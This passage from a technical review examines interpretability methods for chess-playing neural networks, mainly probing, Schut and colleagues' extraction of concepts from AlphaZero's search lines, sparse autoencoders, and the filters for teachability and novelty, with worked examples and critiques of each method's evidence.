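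In Go, Tomlin and colleagues took their labels from human commentary. They found that concepts based on commentators' keywords were easier to read from later layers, while simple patterns of stones were easier to read from earlier ones. AlphaZero's opponent-mate concept also keeps getting easier to read with depth. These results suggest that networks for different games build more demanding concepts out of simpler ones. In Hex, however, long-term concepts peaked before short-term ones, so depth is not a reliable measure of a concept's sophistication.

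Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network since version 12. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) probed this network and compared its evaluations with those of Stockfish's hand-written function. The network put more emphasis on dynamic features of a position and judged king safety differently. This is a problem for studies that treat the hand-written function as the correct answer, because a probe for Stockfish 8's king safety may do badly when the network being probed has a better notion of king safety.

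### Readable concepts may not matter

Probes find correlations, so a probe for king safety may be detecting some other property that usually goes with it. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't help if the two go together there as well. Changing one concept while holding everything else fixed could show which one the probe detects, but this is often impossible in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its own king to check, where you can't change which captures are possible without also changing whether the king is in check. They suggest altering the activations instead, but warn that this may push the network into states it never normally enters.

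Even if a probe has found the right concept, the network may make little use of it. Pálsson and Björnsson tested how much Stockfish's network relies on particular concepts. They trained it without any positions in which, for example, exactly one player had a pair of bishops, then played the resulting program against the normal one for 9,000 games. They measured each concept's importance by the resulting loss in Elo. The losses were 31.6 points for a queen advantage, 21.7 for the bishop pair, 11.7 for a pair of rooks, 10.0 for a pair of knights and 6.7 for opposite-coloured bishops. A sixth concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, was meant to be useless, and removing it lowered Elo by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

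Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. Across the six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with importance. A stronger reason to doubt the usual interpretation of probe scores is that removing the less important concepts from training barely changed how well probes could detect them. For example, a probe could detect the knight-pair advantage in a network that had never trained on a position containing one. Subtracting the untrained network's probe scores left the correlation with importance about the same.

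Subtracting the probe's accuracy on the network trained without the concept worked better. With a neural-network probe, that difference had a correlation of 0.92 with importance. But six concepts are very few for estimating a correlation, and the method requires retraining the network for each concept, which is practical for Stockfish's small network but takes a great deal of compute for AlphaZero. Removing positions from training may also keep the network from learning other useful things, so the Elo losses are only a rough measure of importance.

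### The choice of labels and positions

More recent work has shown how much probing results depend on choices researchers make before training a probe. In a well-known example, Li and colleagues used linear probes to try to read the board from a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The probes had high error rates, which could have suggested that the model had no simple representation of the board. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), linear probes succeeded once researchers changed what they were probing for. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) uses labels of this newer kind, which record whether a square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's piece. The same black piece therefore gets a different label when the turn passes to the other player.

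Probe accuracy also depends on the positions tested. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to imitate Stockfish. They used expert-labelled positions for six strategic concepts, then tested the same probes on 240 positions from Chess960 (Fischer random chess). Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge), from 85.7 to 74.6 percent for pawn play in the centre, and from 77.2 to 72.9 percent for control of the centre. Accuracy also declined with depth, from about 80–85 percent in the early layers to 50–65 percent by layer 15 of 18.

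Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its computation becomes increasingly "alien" in deeper layers. Their evidence doesn't establish either claim. They describe the drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 as 10 to 20 percent, but in percentage points it ranges from about 1 to 12, depending on the concept and the probe. The probe, rather than the network, may also have failed to generalise. A probe trained on ordinary positions may learn to detect whatever usually accompanies a knight outpost in ordinary chess, and those features may be missing in Chess960 even if the network still represents the outpost. They didn't probe the raw input or an untrained network in any of their four experiments, so we don't know how much of the early layers' accuracy comes from the board itself. As with AlphaZero's falling threats score, the decline with depth could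 be because later layers store the concept differently or no longer use it.

Some researchers have therefore begun to combine probing with interventions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews several examples. Karvonen (2024) found that a language model trained only on written chess moves represents the board and uses that representation in its computations. Litman (2026) used ablation to study a single attention head in Maia-3, a small chess network, and found that it suppresses aimless knight moves, an effect that probing alone would not have shown.

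### Concepts without labels

McGrath and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. They treated a layer's activations for one position as a table with 64 rows, one for each square, and 256 columns, one for each channel. They then approximated each row as a weighted sum of 36 patterns across the channels, called factors. The weights can't be negative, so the factors can't cancel each other. They fitted the factors on 10,000 positions and drew each one on the board to see where it was active.

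Some factors were easy to interpret. One in the first layer marked squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away, since a convolutional network needs more layers to compute longer moves. One in layer 3 counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen. These interpretations come from looking at pictures of sample positions, and McGrath and colleagues say the interpretations need quantitative tests before anyone treats them as definitive.

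McGrath and colleagues couldn't interpret most of the factors in later layers. Probe scores for most human concepts also stop rising by about layer 10 of 20. They think that the second half of the network is either choosing a move or computing features that their list of concepts doesn't include. More probes of the same kind can't show which, because they detect only concepts that someone has already labelled.

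## Extracting concepts that nobody has labelled

McGrath and colleagues' factors needed no labels, but each described one position at a time and could be active in a position while being unrelated to the move AlphaZero chose there. Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that guide play over several moves. Their method compares a line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best with lines it rejected, and finds a direction in the activations that distinguishes them. Because the search ranks the lines, nobody has to label them.

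### Static and dynamic concepts

You can find a static concept, such as having both bishops, in a single position, while a dynamic concept only shows up over a sequence of positions. In Schut and colleagues' example of a dynamic concept, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5. AlphaZero plays Qc1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board, which is slow and takes pressure off the king, but is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

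The search for unknown concepts covers only dynamic ones, and static concepts are used to check the method on cases where labels exist. In the published article, a vector **v** for a static concept has to satisfy **v** · **z** ≥ 0 for the activations **z** of every position known to contain the concept. This condition is very weak on its own, because the activations AlphaZero passes between its main layers are never negative, so a vector with only positive weights satisfies it in every position, with or without the concept. The 2023 preprint has a stricter condition, that positions with the concept must score at least as high as positions without it.

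### From a search tree to a list of inequalities

The method starts with positions that probably involve advanced ideas. Schut and colleagues went through AlphaZero's games with two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, and kept the positions where the two policy heads gave the highest probability to different moves. They looked for concepts in layer 19, the last of the main layers, and layer 23, which belongs to the policy head. They chose late layers because these tend to hold more complex concepts and are more likely to influence the move.

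They then run Monte Carlo tree search from each position. In the chosen rollout, each player makes the move with the best estimated value. An inferior rollout is another path through the same tree, with a lower value or fewer visits. Both rollouts are sequences of positions, so the network can produce activations for every position in them. **z**<sub>t</sub>⁺ denotes the activations after *t* plies of the chosen rollout, and **z**<sub>t</sub>⁻ denotes those after *t* plies of the inferior one.

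Schut and colleagues consider three reasons why the search might prefer the chosen line:

- **It increases some concept.** For example, the line may make White's pieces more active.
- **It avoids some concept.** For example, the line may avoid losing a piece. Chess players call this kind of planning prophylactic.
- **No reason.** The lines are about equally good and the choice between them is arbitrary.

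They drop pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, which is meant to remove the arbitrary choices. For a plan that increases a concept, they solve this problem, where *T* is the length of the line:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**<sub>t</sub>⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>t</sub>⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T*

The L1 norm, ‖**v**‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in **v**. McGrath and colleagues used the same penalty to make their probes sparse, and Schut and colleagues use it to keep irrelevant information out of a concept. The problem is also convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall.

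For a plan that avoids a concept, the inequality is reversed. If **v** solves the original problem, then −**v** solves the reversed one, so the same pair of lines gives one vector for "make the pieces more active" and its exact opposite for "don't let the pieces become passive". A person would have to look at the positions to decide which description is better, and sometimes there may be no real difference.

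Two lines of play differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the plan, so a single comparison leaves too many possible vectors. Schut and colleagues therefore compare the chosen line with several inferior ones. The first inferior line departs from it at the starting position, the next one after one ply, the next after two, and so on. All of them have to fit the same vector:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**<sub>t</sub>⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>t,j</sub>⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *T* − 5

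Here *j* marks where the inferior line begins, and it is at most *T* − 5 so that the line is long enough to be useful. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the method uses only the inequalities from every second ply.

### Why zero has to be ruled out

As printed in both the preprint and the published article, the two problems have a useless solution, which is to set every weight in **v** to zero. Both sides of every inequality are then zero, so all the inequalities hold, and the L1 norm is as small as it can be. Schut and colleagues did get working vectors, so their program must have excluded this solution somehow. The usual fix is to require the chosen line to beat the inferior one by at least a fixed margin, such as 1.

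Suppose a layer has only two activations, and we have two pairs of positions. In the first pair, subtracting the inferior position's activations from the chosen position's gives (2, 1). In the second, it gives (2, −1). If **v** = (*a*, *b*), a margin of 1 requires:

2*a* + *b* ≥ 1

2*a* − *b* ≥ 1

Adding the two inequalities gives 4*a* ≥ 2, so *a* has to be at least 0.5. With *a* = 0.5, setting *b* to zero satisfies both inequalities and adds nothing to the norm, so the solution is **v** = (0.5, 0). The first activation gets a positive weight because it was higher on the chosen line both times, while the second gets a weight of zero because it was higher once and lower once.

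The example also shows why several comparisons help. With only one pair, whose difference is (2, 3), the vector with the smallest L1 norm would be (0, ⅓), because the second activation differs more and needs a smaller weight to reach the margin. If that activation was higher only by chance, the vector would not represent the concept. Adding a second pair with a difference of (2, −3) rules this vector out and gives (0.5, 0) again.

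The size of the margin doesn't affect the direction, since doubling it just doubles **v**. Fixing the norm at 1 and maximizing the smallest gap between the lines gives the same direction. With a margin, though, the comparisons can only begin after the two lines separate, because identical positions have a difference of zero and no vector can turn that into 1. A margin also lets us detect when no vector works. For example, if one pair differs by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0), no vector can satisfy both, and the computer reports that there is no solution, whereas without a margin it would return the zero vector.

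### Tests on concepts people already know

A vector's success on the lines it was fitted to is almost no evidence that it represents a concept. If the chosen line is 10 plies long, there are five inferior lines and at most 50 inequalities to satisfy, but the vector has 16,384 adjustable weights, one for each activation in layer 19. Unless the differences between the lines happen to duplicate or cancel each other, some vector will satisfy all 50, even if we had flipped a coin to decide which line to call better. Minimising the L1 norm selects a solution with at most 50 nonzero weights, but a solution that sparse can still fit by chance.

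The inequalities need to hold on new positions. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues tested this with labelled concepts, fitting each vector on some positions and checking it on others. The inequalities held 99 percent of the time for concepts about pieces at layer 19, 92 percent for strategic themes such as recapturing, and 76 percent for concepts from Stockfish's evaluation. A random vector would be right about half the time when comparing two positions, because the opposite vector is equally likely and would be right whenever the first is wrong.

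The result for pieces mainly shows that the solver works, since the pieces' positions are already in the input. The strategic themes are a better test because they are closer to the ideas that Schut and colleagues hope to find. Stockfish's concepts average 76 percent, but individual concepts score anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. A score of 0 is surprising because a vector with no information about the concept should get about half the comparisons right. It could come from a very small test set, or from a vector that captured something correlated positively with the concept in one set of positions and negatively in the other.

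The method often needed only about ten examples for a concept about pieces. This matters because people can't supply thousands of examples of an idea they haven't identified yet. Unfamiliar ideas may well need more examples, though.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect what AlphaZero does. They amplified a concept by adding its vector to the network's activations while it worked on chess puzzles, and good vectors helped it solve them. This is better evidence than the inequalities alone that the network uses the concept, because a vector that merely correlated with a strategic theme shouldn't help it find the right move. To know whether the gain comes from that particular theme, we would also want to see how much vectors for other themes help on the same puzzles.

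In all these tests, a person had already sorted the examples by concept. The tests show that the method can usually recover a direction when the examples share a concept, but they can't show that the chosen and inferior lines from an unlabelled position differ by a concept.

For an unlabelled concept, the closest equivalent to a test set is a collection of other positions, called prototypes, where the same vector separates the chosen line from an inferior one. Finding some prototypes is weak evidence by itself. If a random vector had an independent 50 percent chance of passing each of 10 comparisons, it would pass all of them in about one position in 1,000, so a search through 100,000 positions would turn up roughly 100 false prototypes. The real number would probably be higher, because neighbouring positions in a line resemble each other and so the comparisons aren't independent. This is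 one reason the method needs further filters for whether a concept is teachable and new.

### Is a concept a single direction?

The results for strategic themes support Schut and colleagues' assumption that concepts are directions. But a direction can separate examples of a concept well and still be a poor representation of it.

In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) examined this in image classifiers. She made pictures of coloured and patterned shapes, controlling which properties appeared together. When red shapes were more often triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became entangled. A standard test of which concepts a network relies on then gave "red" a higher score for the class of striped triangles. Many properties in chess also occur together. For example, attacks on the king usually come with active pieces, so a vector for one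 will tend to include some of the other.

Schut also found that concept vectors can depend on location. A vector trained on pictures with stripes on the left differs from one trained on pictures with stripes on the right. McGrath and colleagues suspected a similar weakness in their sparse probes of AlphaZero. A vector fitted only to attacks on a king on g8 could miss the same attack on a king on b8. Fitting the vector to lines from several positions would help, but only if whoever runs the method already suspects that those positions share an idea.

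Vectors can also be inconsistent between layers. In an image classifier, Schut took a vector for stripes from one layer and calculated what it becomes at a later layer. The result differed from the vector she got by training directly at the later layer. So two vectors with the same label at layers 19 and 23 of AlphaZero may not represent the same concept.

A sparse vector may also detect a concept well but be a weak means of controlling it. Suppose the network stores a concept equally in two activations, so that every pair of positions differs by (2, 2). The vectors (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) all reach a margin of 1 with an L1 norm of 0.5, so any of them can detect the concept. But adding the first vector to the activations changes only half of what the network uses. If amplification has a disappointing effect, that therefore doesn't prove the concept is missing.

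### Does one concept explain the plan?

Good plans often do several things at once. For example, a pawn move might gain space and also prevent an attack. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may contain multiple concepts, but their method searches for only one.

The method can miss a concept that always appears alongside another. Suppose the first activation in the same example now stands for space and the second for safety, and both always rise together by the same amount. The method could then return a vector for either concept or for a mixture of the two. If it returned only space, someone who studied the vector would miss half of the plan. More inferior lines help when they separate the two concepts, for instance if one line gains just as much space but leaves the king exposed. Schut and colleagues use several inferior lines partly because this makes the vector less likely to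 mix unrelated concepts. Adding lines won't help if the two concepts occur together in every line the search explores.

### A concept, or just a better position?

A more serious worry is that the vector may only represent "AlphaZero is doing well". Schut and colleagues discard pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, so in many of the remaining pairs the chosen line leads to clearly better positions. Such a vector could separate those pairs without representing any plan. The network probably has such a direction, because McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's total score quite well from a weighted sum of the activations in AlphaZero's later layers.

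Starting inferior lines at different depths gives some protection against this. When an inferior line begins with a bad move by AlphaZero's opponent, AlphaZero stands better on that line than on the chosen one, so the "stands better" vector fails the inequality. But a genuine concept can fail in the same way. If AlphaZero's plan is to gain space, a weak reply may let it gain more space than on the chosen line. It would be useful to train a probe for the value head's output at the same layer and check how closely each extracted vector matches the probe.

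Besides the three reasons already given, the search may choose a line because of a calculation that works only in that exact position. In one of the puzzles that Schut and colleagues describe, White's bishop goes to g5 to provoke Black into playing a pawn to h6, then retreats to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is then better, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6. This could be a general idea about provoking a weakness before a long-term sacrifice, or a long calculation that happens to succeed because of one pawn.

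The method partly guards against simple tactics, because the inequality has to hold throughout the line. If a tactic wins a rook on the ninth ply, a vector for "has an extra rook" will not separate the lines in the first eight plies. But a vector for "is about to win a rook" could satisfy the inequality from the start if the network predicts the win that far ahead. To distinguish an idea from a calculation, we need to know whether the same vector is useful in other positions, especially ones where the original tactic doesn't work.

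### Sparse autoencoders

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each concept. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a whole dictionary of directions at once. It is a small network trained to compress a layer's activations into a short list of active features and then rebuild the activations from them:

**f** = ReLU(**W**<sub>e</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>e</sub>)

**ẑ** = **W**<sub>d</sub>**f** + **b**<sub>d</sub>

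Here **f** lists how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder learns the matrices **W**<sub>e</sub> and **W**<sub>d</sub> and the constants **b**<sub>e</sub> and **b**<sub>d</sub>. In the basic version, training minimises ‖**z** − **ẑ**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features for one position. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has activations, so the features can specialise. Each column of **W**<sub>d</sub> is the direction for one feature and plays the same role as a concept vector.

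The convex method applies an L1 norm to the concept vector to keep most of its weights at zero, so a concept has to involve few activations. An autoencoder also uses an L1 norm, but applies it to the features so that few are active in each position. Each feature's direction can still involve any number of activations. An autoencoder therefore suits a network that spreads its concepts over many activations, and would be less vulnerable to the half-a-concept problem above.

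The disadvantage of an autoencoder is that it is trained to reconstruct activations, not to find plans. A feature for a pawn on e4, which is useful in a huge number of positions, reduces the reconstruction error much more than a feature for a rare strategic idea. The researcher ends up with thousands of features and has to work out which ones matter to a move. The convex method starts from a choice between moves, so it at least searches for concepts related to that choice.

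Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on language models that had learned chess and Othello from written moves. The autoencoders' features captured much of the board state, but less than linear probes trained with labels did. This is some reason for caution about unknown concepts, because if an autoencoder misses facts as basic as where pieces stand, its failure to show a subtle strategic idea is very weak evidence that the model lacks that idea. The results may not carry over to AlphaZero or Lc0, since these language models were trained to predict moves in text and weren't superhuman players.

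Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) combines the two approaches by applying a sparse autoencoder to Lc0 and comparing better and worse lines from the search, as Schut and colleagues did. The autoencoder's design encourages features that differ between the two lines, which directs it towards features relevant to the choice between them. Because its dictionary is shared across many positions, a feature is more likely to represent something general than a vector fitted to one position's search tree.

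Poupart reports finding and interpreting new strategic concepts, and includes automated checks that the dictionaries are relevant. The interpretations rest mainly on looking at examples, which has the same weakness as McGrath and colleagues' pictures of factors, because people are good at finding a theme in any small set of chess positions. The contrast also inherits the problem that two lines may differ only because one is better for the player, in which case a feature for "winning" would distinguish them very well.

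Similar contrasts are possible outside chess. Burns and colleagues (2022) used pairs of contradictory statements to look for a direction in language models' activations that corresponds to truth. Their method uses the fact that both statements in a pair can't be true, but needs no labels showing which one is. AlphaZero provides more information, because its search also identifies the better line, usually with good reason.

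Newer work on Lc0 has moved from dictionaries of stored features towards transcoders, which Lin and colleagues (2026) use to trace how one feature leads to another. Knowing a feature's place in the computation is useful for finding a new idea to teach, but not essential. A player first needs to know that the feature represents an idea that works in more than one position, and that strong players don't already know it by another name.

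## Testing whether an extracted concept is new and teachable

Schut and colleagues filtered their candidate vectors for teachability and novelty before they showed any to a grandmaster. Whether the survivors belong in M−H, the knowledge only the machine has, depends on what it means for humans to lack a concept. There are at least three possibilities:

- **People have no name for it.** Players may still act on the idea all the time, as a matter of feel.
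- **People don't apply it in such positions.** Every strong player knows that provoking a pawn move can weaken a king, but few would do it to prepare a queen sacrifice several moves later.
- **People can't grasp it.** Even with good examples and plenty of time, nobody learns to use it.

When discussing the concepts they found, Schut and colleagues focus mostly on how ideas are applied. They suspect that humans have fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines the same ideas more freely.

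### Ideas that AlphaZero learned late

The filtering begins with the choice of positions, the ones where two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart prefer different moves. In the preprint, the weaker version is a copy from training step 512,000. Schut and colleagues found 3,974 such disagreements in 1,308 games, or about three per game. (The preprint gives the stronger version an expected score of 0.68, but the Elo formula gives 0.61.)

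The reasoning is that a disagreement probably involves something AlphaZero learned late, and that ideas learned late tend to be complicated. But this compares AlphaZero only with itself, and it may learn some textbook ideas late. With search, a version only 75 points weaker is almost certainly superhuman too, so an idea both versions have may never cause a disagreement, even if no human has thought of it. Some disagreements will also be between two equally good moves.

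### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

The next filter tests whether a concept is teachable, using an earlier copy of AlphaZero as the student:

1. Run the search on many positions to find prototypes for the candidate vector, and split them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Go back through AlphaZero's checkpoints to the latest one whose policy head agrees with the final network's top move in less than 20 percent of test prototypes. This checkpoint is the student, and the final network is the teacher.
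3. Train the student to copy the teacher's move probabilities on the training prototypes.
4. Count how often the two agree on the test prototypes.

The training step minimises the sum, over the training prototypes, of

KL(**π**<sub>t</sub>, **π**<sub>s</sub>) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>t</sub>(*a*) log [π<sub>t</sub>(*a*) / π<sub>s</sub>(*a*)]

where *a* runs over the possible moves, **π**<sub>t</sub> is the teacher's policy and **π**<sub>s</sub> is the student's. The sum is zero when the two policies are identical. It has the same effect as the middle term of AlphaZero's own training formula, except that the student imitates the teacher's policy head instead of a search. This is a slight mismatch, because the concept vectors came from lines the search preferred. If the search finds a plan that the policy head misses, the student learns the wrong move.

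Lessons from a stronger player might improve the student's chess in general, so Schut and colleagues also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games and tested both students on both kinds of position. In the examples they plot, the student is the checkpoint from step 16,000. Training on prototypes improved play on unseen prototypes, whose answers the student couldn't have memorised, faster than training on random positions did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student trained on them had reached a level that takes between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

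However, the student trained on prototypes also improved more on *random* positions than the student trained on random positions did. If the prototypes taught one particular idea, we would expect their advantage to appear mainly on positions that need that idea. They may just be better training examples in general, for instance because the best line stands out more clearly.

The student in these examples is also very weak. In McGrath and colleagues' study, Kramnik thought AlphaZero still judged material crudely at step 16,000. If Schut and colleagues' network developed at a similar pace, their student still had a lot to learn about what pieces are worth, and almost any sensible set of positions could have helped it.

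A better comparison would be a student trained on prototypes of a different concept. If each student improves most on the concept it was taught, such as space or king safety, then the particular concept matters. Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would lead to no improvement, and their preprint includes a baseline with random concepts. But training on random positions improved the student somewhat, so they presumably mean no improvement beyond that.

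The test involves no people, so it can't show that they lack a name for the concept or don't apply it. The student's success is also weak evidence that people can grasp the concept, because the student is an earlier version of the teacher network and may already have most of what it needs to represent the concept. Schut and colleagues accept that some concepts may be too hard for humans. The test is more useful for rejecting candidates, since a concept that AlphaZero can't teach to an earlier version of itself is a poor choice to teach to grandmasters.

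### From 1,000 candidates to about 17

The teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts, and a novelty filter then removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

The filter that rejects nearly all of the discarded concepts uses no human data, and almost three quarters of the concepts that reach the comparison with human games pass it. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6 percent rejection rate to their rule for choosing the student. That rule alone doesn't seem to explain the rate, because a sufficiently early checkpoint should disagree with the teacher about almost everything. Many candidates probably failed because they applied to only one position, a problem Schut and colleagues say they expected.

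A filter that rejects nearly everything can still be unreliable. If all 1,000 vectors were worthless and each had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, about 50 would pass, twice as many as did. Luck probably doesn't explain the plotted examples, where a few prototypes replaced at least 10,000 steps of self-play. The whole set could be checked by putting 1,000 random vectors through the same filter and counting how many pass.

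### Do AlphaZero's games contain more than human games?

Before scoring individual concepts, Schut and colleagues looked for general evidence that M−H contains anything. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each set and layer, they put the activations in a matrix with one row per position and computed its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. For example, the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. Schut and colleagues treat the rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts.

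| Where | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have 412 more dimensions than the human games at layer 19, a difference of about 5 percent, and 227 more at layer 23. If the counts are exact, at least 412 directions at layer 19 occur in AlphaZero's games but not in the human games.

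The ranks don't show how much the two sets of directions overlap. The human directions could all lie within AlphaZero's, or the two sets could have no direction in common, since 7,857 and 8,269 add up to less than 16,384. Stacking the two matrices and computing the rank of the result would settle this. If that rank were 9,000, AlphaZero's games would add 1,143 dimensions to the human ones, and the human games would add 731 to AlphaZero's. Extra dimensions don't necessarily mean extra knowledge, because AlphaZero's own network computed those 731, so they can't be knowledge that it lacks.

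Both sets of positions go through AlphaZero's network, so the human matrix contains AlphaZero's activations in positions that grandmasters reached, rather than what grandmasters know. Suppose a grandmaster reaches the position from the previous section and plays Rxh5, never considering AlphaZero's Qc1. AlphaZero's activations for the Qc1 plan still go into the human matrix, so an idea that the player missed counts as human. An idea that grandmasters already know could also count as new. For example, they may understand an endgame but almost never play it out, because one of them resigns first.

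Schut and colleagues consider a related objection, that AlphaZero's games are longer and may contain more varied positions. They reply that greater variety should also raise the rank of the input, but AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower input rank, 728 against 730. They conclude that something else must explain the difference in the later layers.

This reply doesn't work, because the input rank can miss new combinations of pieces. Suppose one input entry marks a knight on f5, another marks a queen on h5, and the network computes a third number that is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The first collection of games has positions with either piece but never both, so its rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The second collection also has a position with both, which adds the row (1, 1, 1). The first two columns have rank 2 in both collections, but the full rows have rank 2 in the first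 collection and rank 3 in the second. The extra dimension comes from a new arrangement of pieces, and a player who has never had that arrangement on the board may already know exactly how to play it.

The input ranks may also be close to an upper limit. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 entries for the current board, and 32 of these are always zero because pawns can't stand on the first or last row. That leaves 736, just above both measured ranks. The input also includes earlier positions, so this could be a coincidence. But if the rank mostly reflects the current board, any large collection of games would have a rank of about 730, however varied it was.

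The measured rank also depends on a cutoff. A computer finds the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend in each independent direction, and counts those above the cutoff. With singular values of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.0001, the rank could be 4, 3 or 2, depending on the cutoff. A 5 percent gap in rank between the two sets of games could come from many weak directions that fall just above the cutoff for one set and just below it for the other. The gap would be more convincing if it persisted across a range of cutoffs and in repeated samples of games.

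### Scoring one concept at a time

The novelty score applies the same comparison to a single concept vector **v**. Schut and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which factors each matrix as **Z** = **UΣV**ᵀ, to get a set of basis vectors for each collection of games. They then check how well *k* basis vectors from each collection can rebuild **v**. Writing **h**<sub>i</sub> for the human basis vectors and **a**<sub>i</sub> for AlphaZero's, the score is

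min<sub>β</sub> ‖**v** − Σ β<sub>i</sub>**h**<sub>i</sub>‖² − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖**v** − Σ γ<sub>i</sub>**a**<sub>i</sub>‖²

where both sums run from 1 to *k*. As a small example, take **v** = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *k* = 1, with (1, 0, 0) as the human basis vector and (0, 1, 0) as AlphaZero's. The human vector leaves an error of 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.36, so the score is 0.28. A concept passes if its score is positive for every *k* they try. They use the same *k* for both collections because AlphaZero's higher rank would otherwise give it an advantage.

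The formula in both the preprint and the published article mistakenly takes the basis vectors from the columns of **U**. If each position is stored as a row, those columns have 17,184 entries, one per position. A concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384, one per activation, so the two can't be subtracted. The columns of **V** have the right length. Schut and colleagues presumably used **V** in their program, or stored each position as a column, which would make **U** correct.

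This filter comes closest to testing whether people apply a concept, since it favours directions that are more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. However, it has the same weakness as the rank comparison, because the human basis again comes from AlphaZero's activations. The candidates' vectors also come from AlphaZero's preferred lines in AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's basis might reconstruct them better even if the ideas were ordinary. There is no minimum margin, so a candidate passes even if AlphaZero's basis is only slightly better, as long as it is better for every *k*.

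To measure how much a vector's novelty score benefits from coming from AlphaZero's own games, we could extract vectors for pins, forks and other textbook ideas from those games and score them in the same way. If about 73 percent of those also passed, passing would not be evidence that a concept is new.

### Can a new idea have familiar parts?

Schut and colleagues defend such an indirect measure. They argue that judging novelty from a description is subjective, because almost any complex chess idea is related to something general and well known, such as sacrificing material. A description has to use existing words, so it will make the idea sound familiar, and a truly new concept may need a new term. Their method also doesn't produce descriptions.

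A familiar label is weak evidence against novelty. "Queen sacrifice" covers many ideas, and a player can know the term without having seen most of them. But if familiar parts never count against a concept's novelty, it is hard to say what would show that a concept is old. The numerical score doesn't solve this, because it measures which games an idea appears in rather than whether players know it.

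They tried to relate the concepts they found to named ones by fitting a graph whose links reflect how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The graph linked the concept behind the Bg5 puzzle, in which White provokes a pawn move and later gives up the queen, to White's space and to recapturing. The preprint also includes a regression on known concepts. Neither method can establish that a concept has no name, because whatever the listed concepts don't explain might be a known concept missing from the list. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be immediately clear what the puzzles for the Bg5 concept have in common.

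Later work hasn't supplied a much better measure. The closest is by Lomasov and colleagues, whose probes for human concepts became less accurate in a chess transformer's deeper layers. Even setting aside the problems with those probes, the drop in accuracy only measures distance from a short list of human concepts, and random noise would be further from that list than any new idea.

### What a stricter test would need

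The main requirement is evidence about humans that doesn't come from AlphaZero's activations. To test whether players apply a concept, researchers could search databases of human games for positions where it suggests the best plan, and count how often strong players chose that plan. They would need to compare this rate with how often the same players find other moves that are equally strong and equally hard to calculate, because players also miss moves for reasons other than lacking a concept. Researchers could also train a network only to predict grandmasters' moves and see whether it picks the plan.

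Researchers could test whether a concept already has a name by mixing prototype positions from several concepts and asking strong players to sort them into groups. If the groups matched the concept vectors and the players agreed on a name for each, the concepts would already be known. If the players couldn't sort the positions, the concept might be new to them, or the vector might not represent a single concept. Including prototypes of textbook concepts would show how well players can do the task. Only a teaching experiment can show whether people can understand a concept.

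Outsiders can't repeat the rank comparison or the novelty scores on AlphaZero, because its code and games are proprietary. But Schut and colleagues published the prototypes from their human experiment, which are enough for the database search and the sorting task. The checks with random vectors and textbook concepts need access to a network and its search, which Lc0 provides.

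## Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

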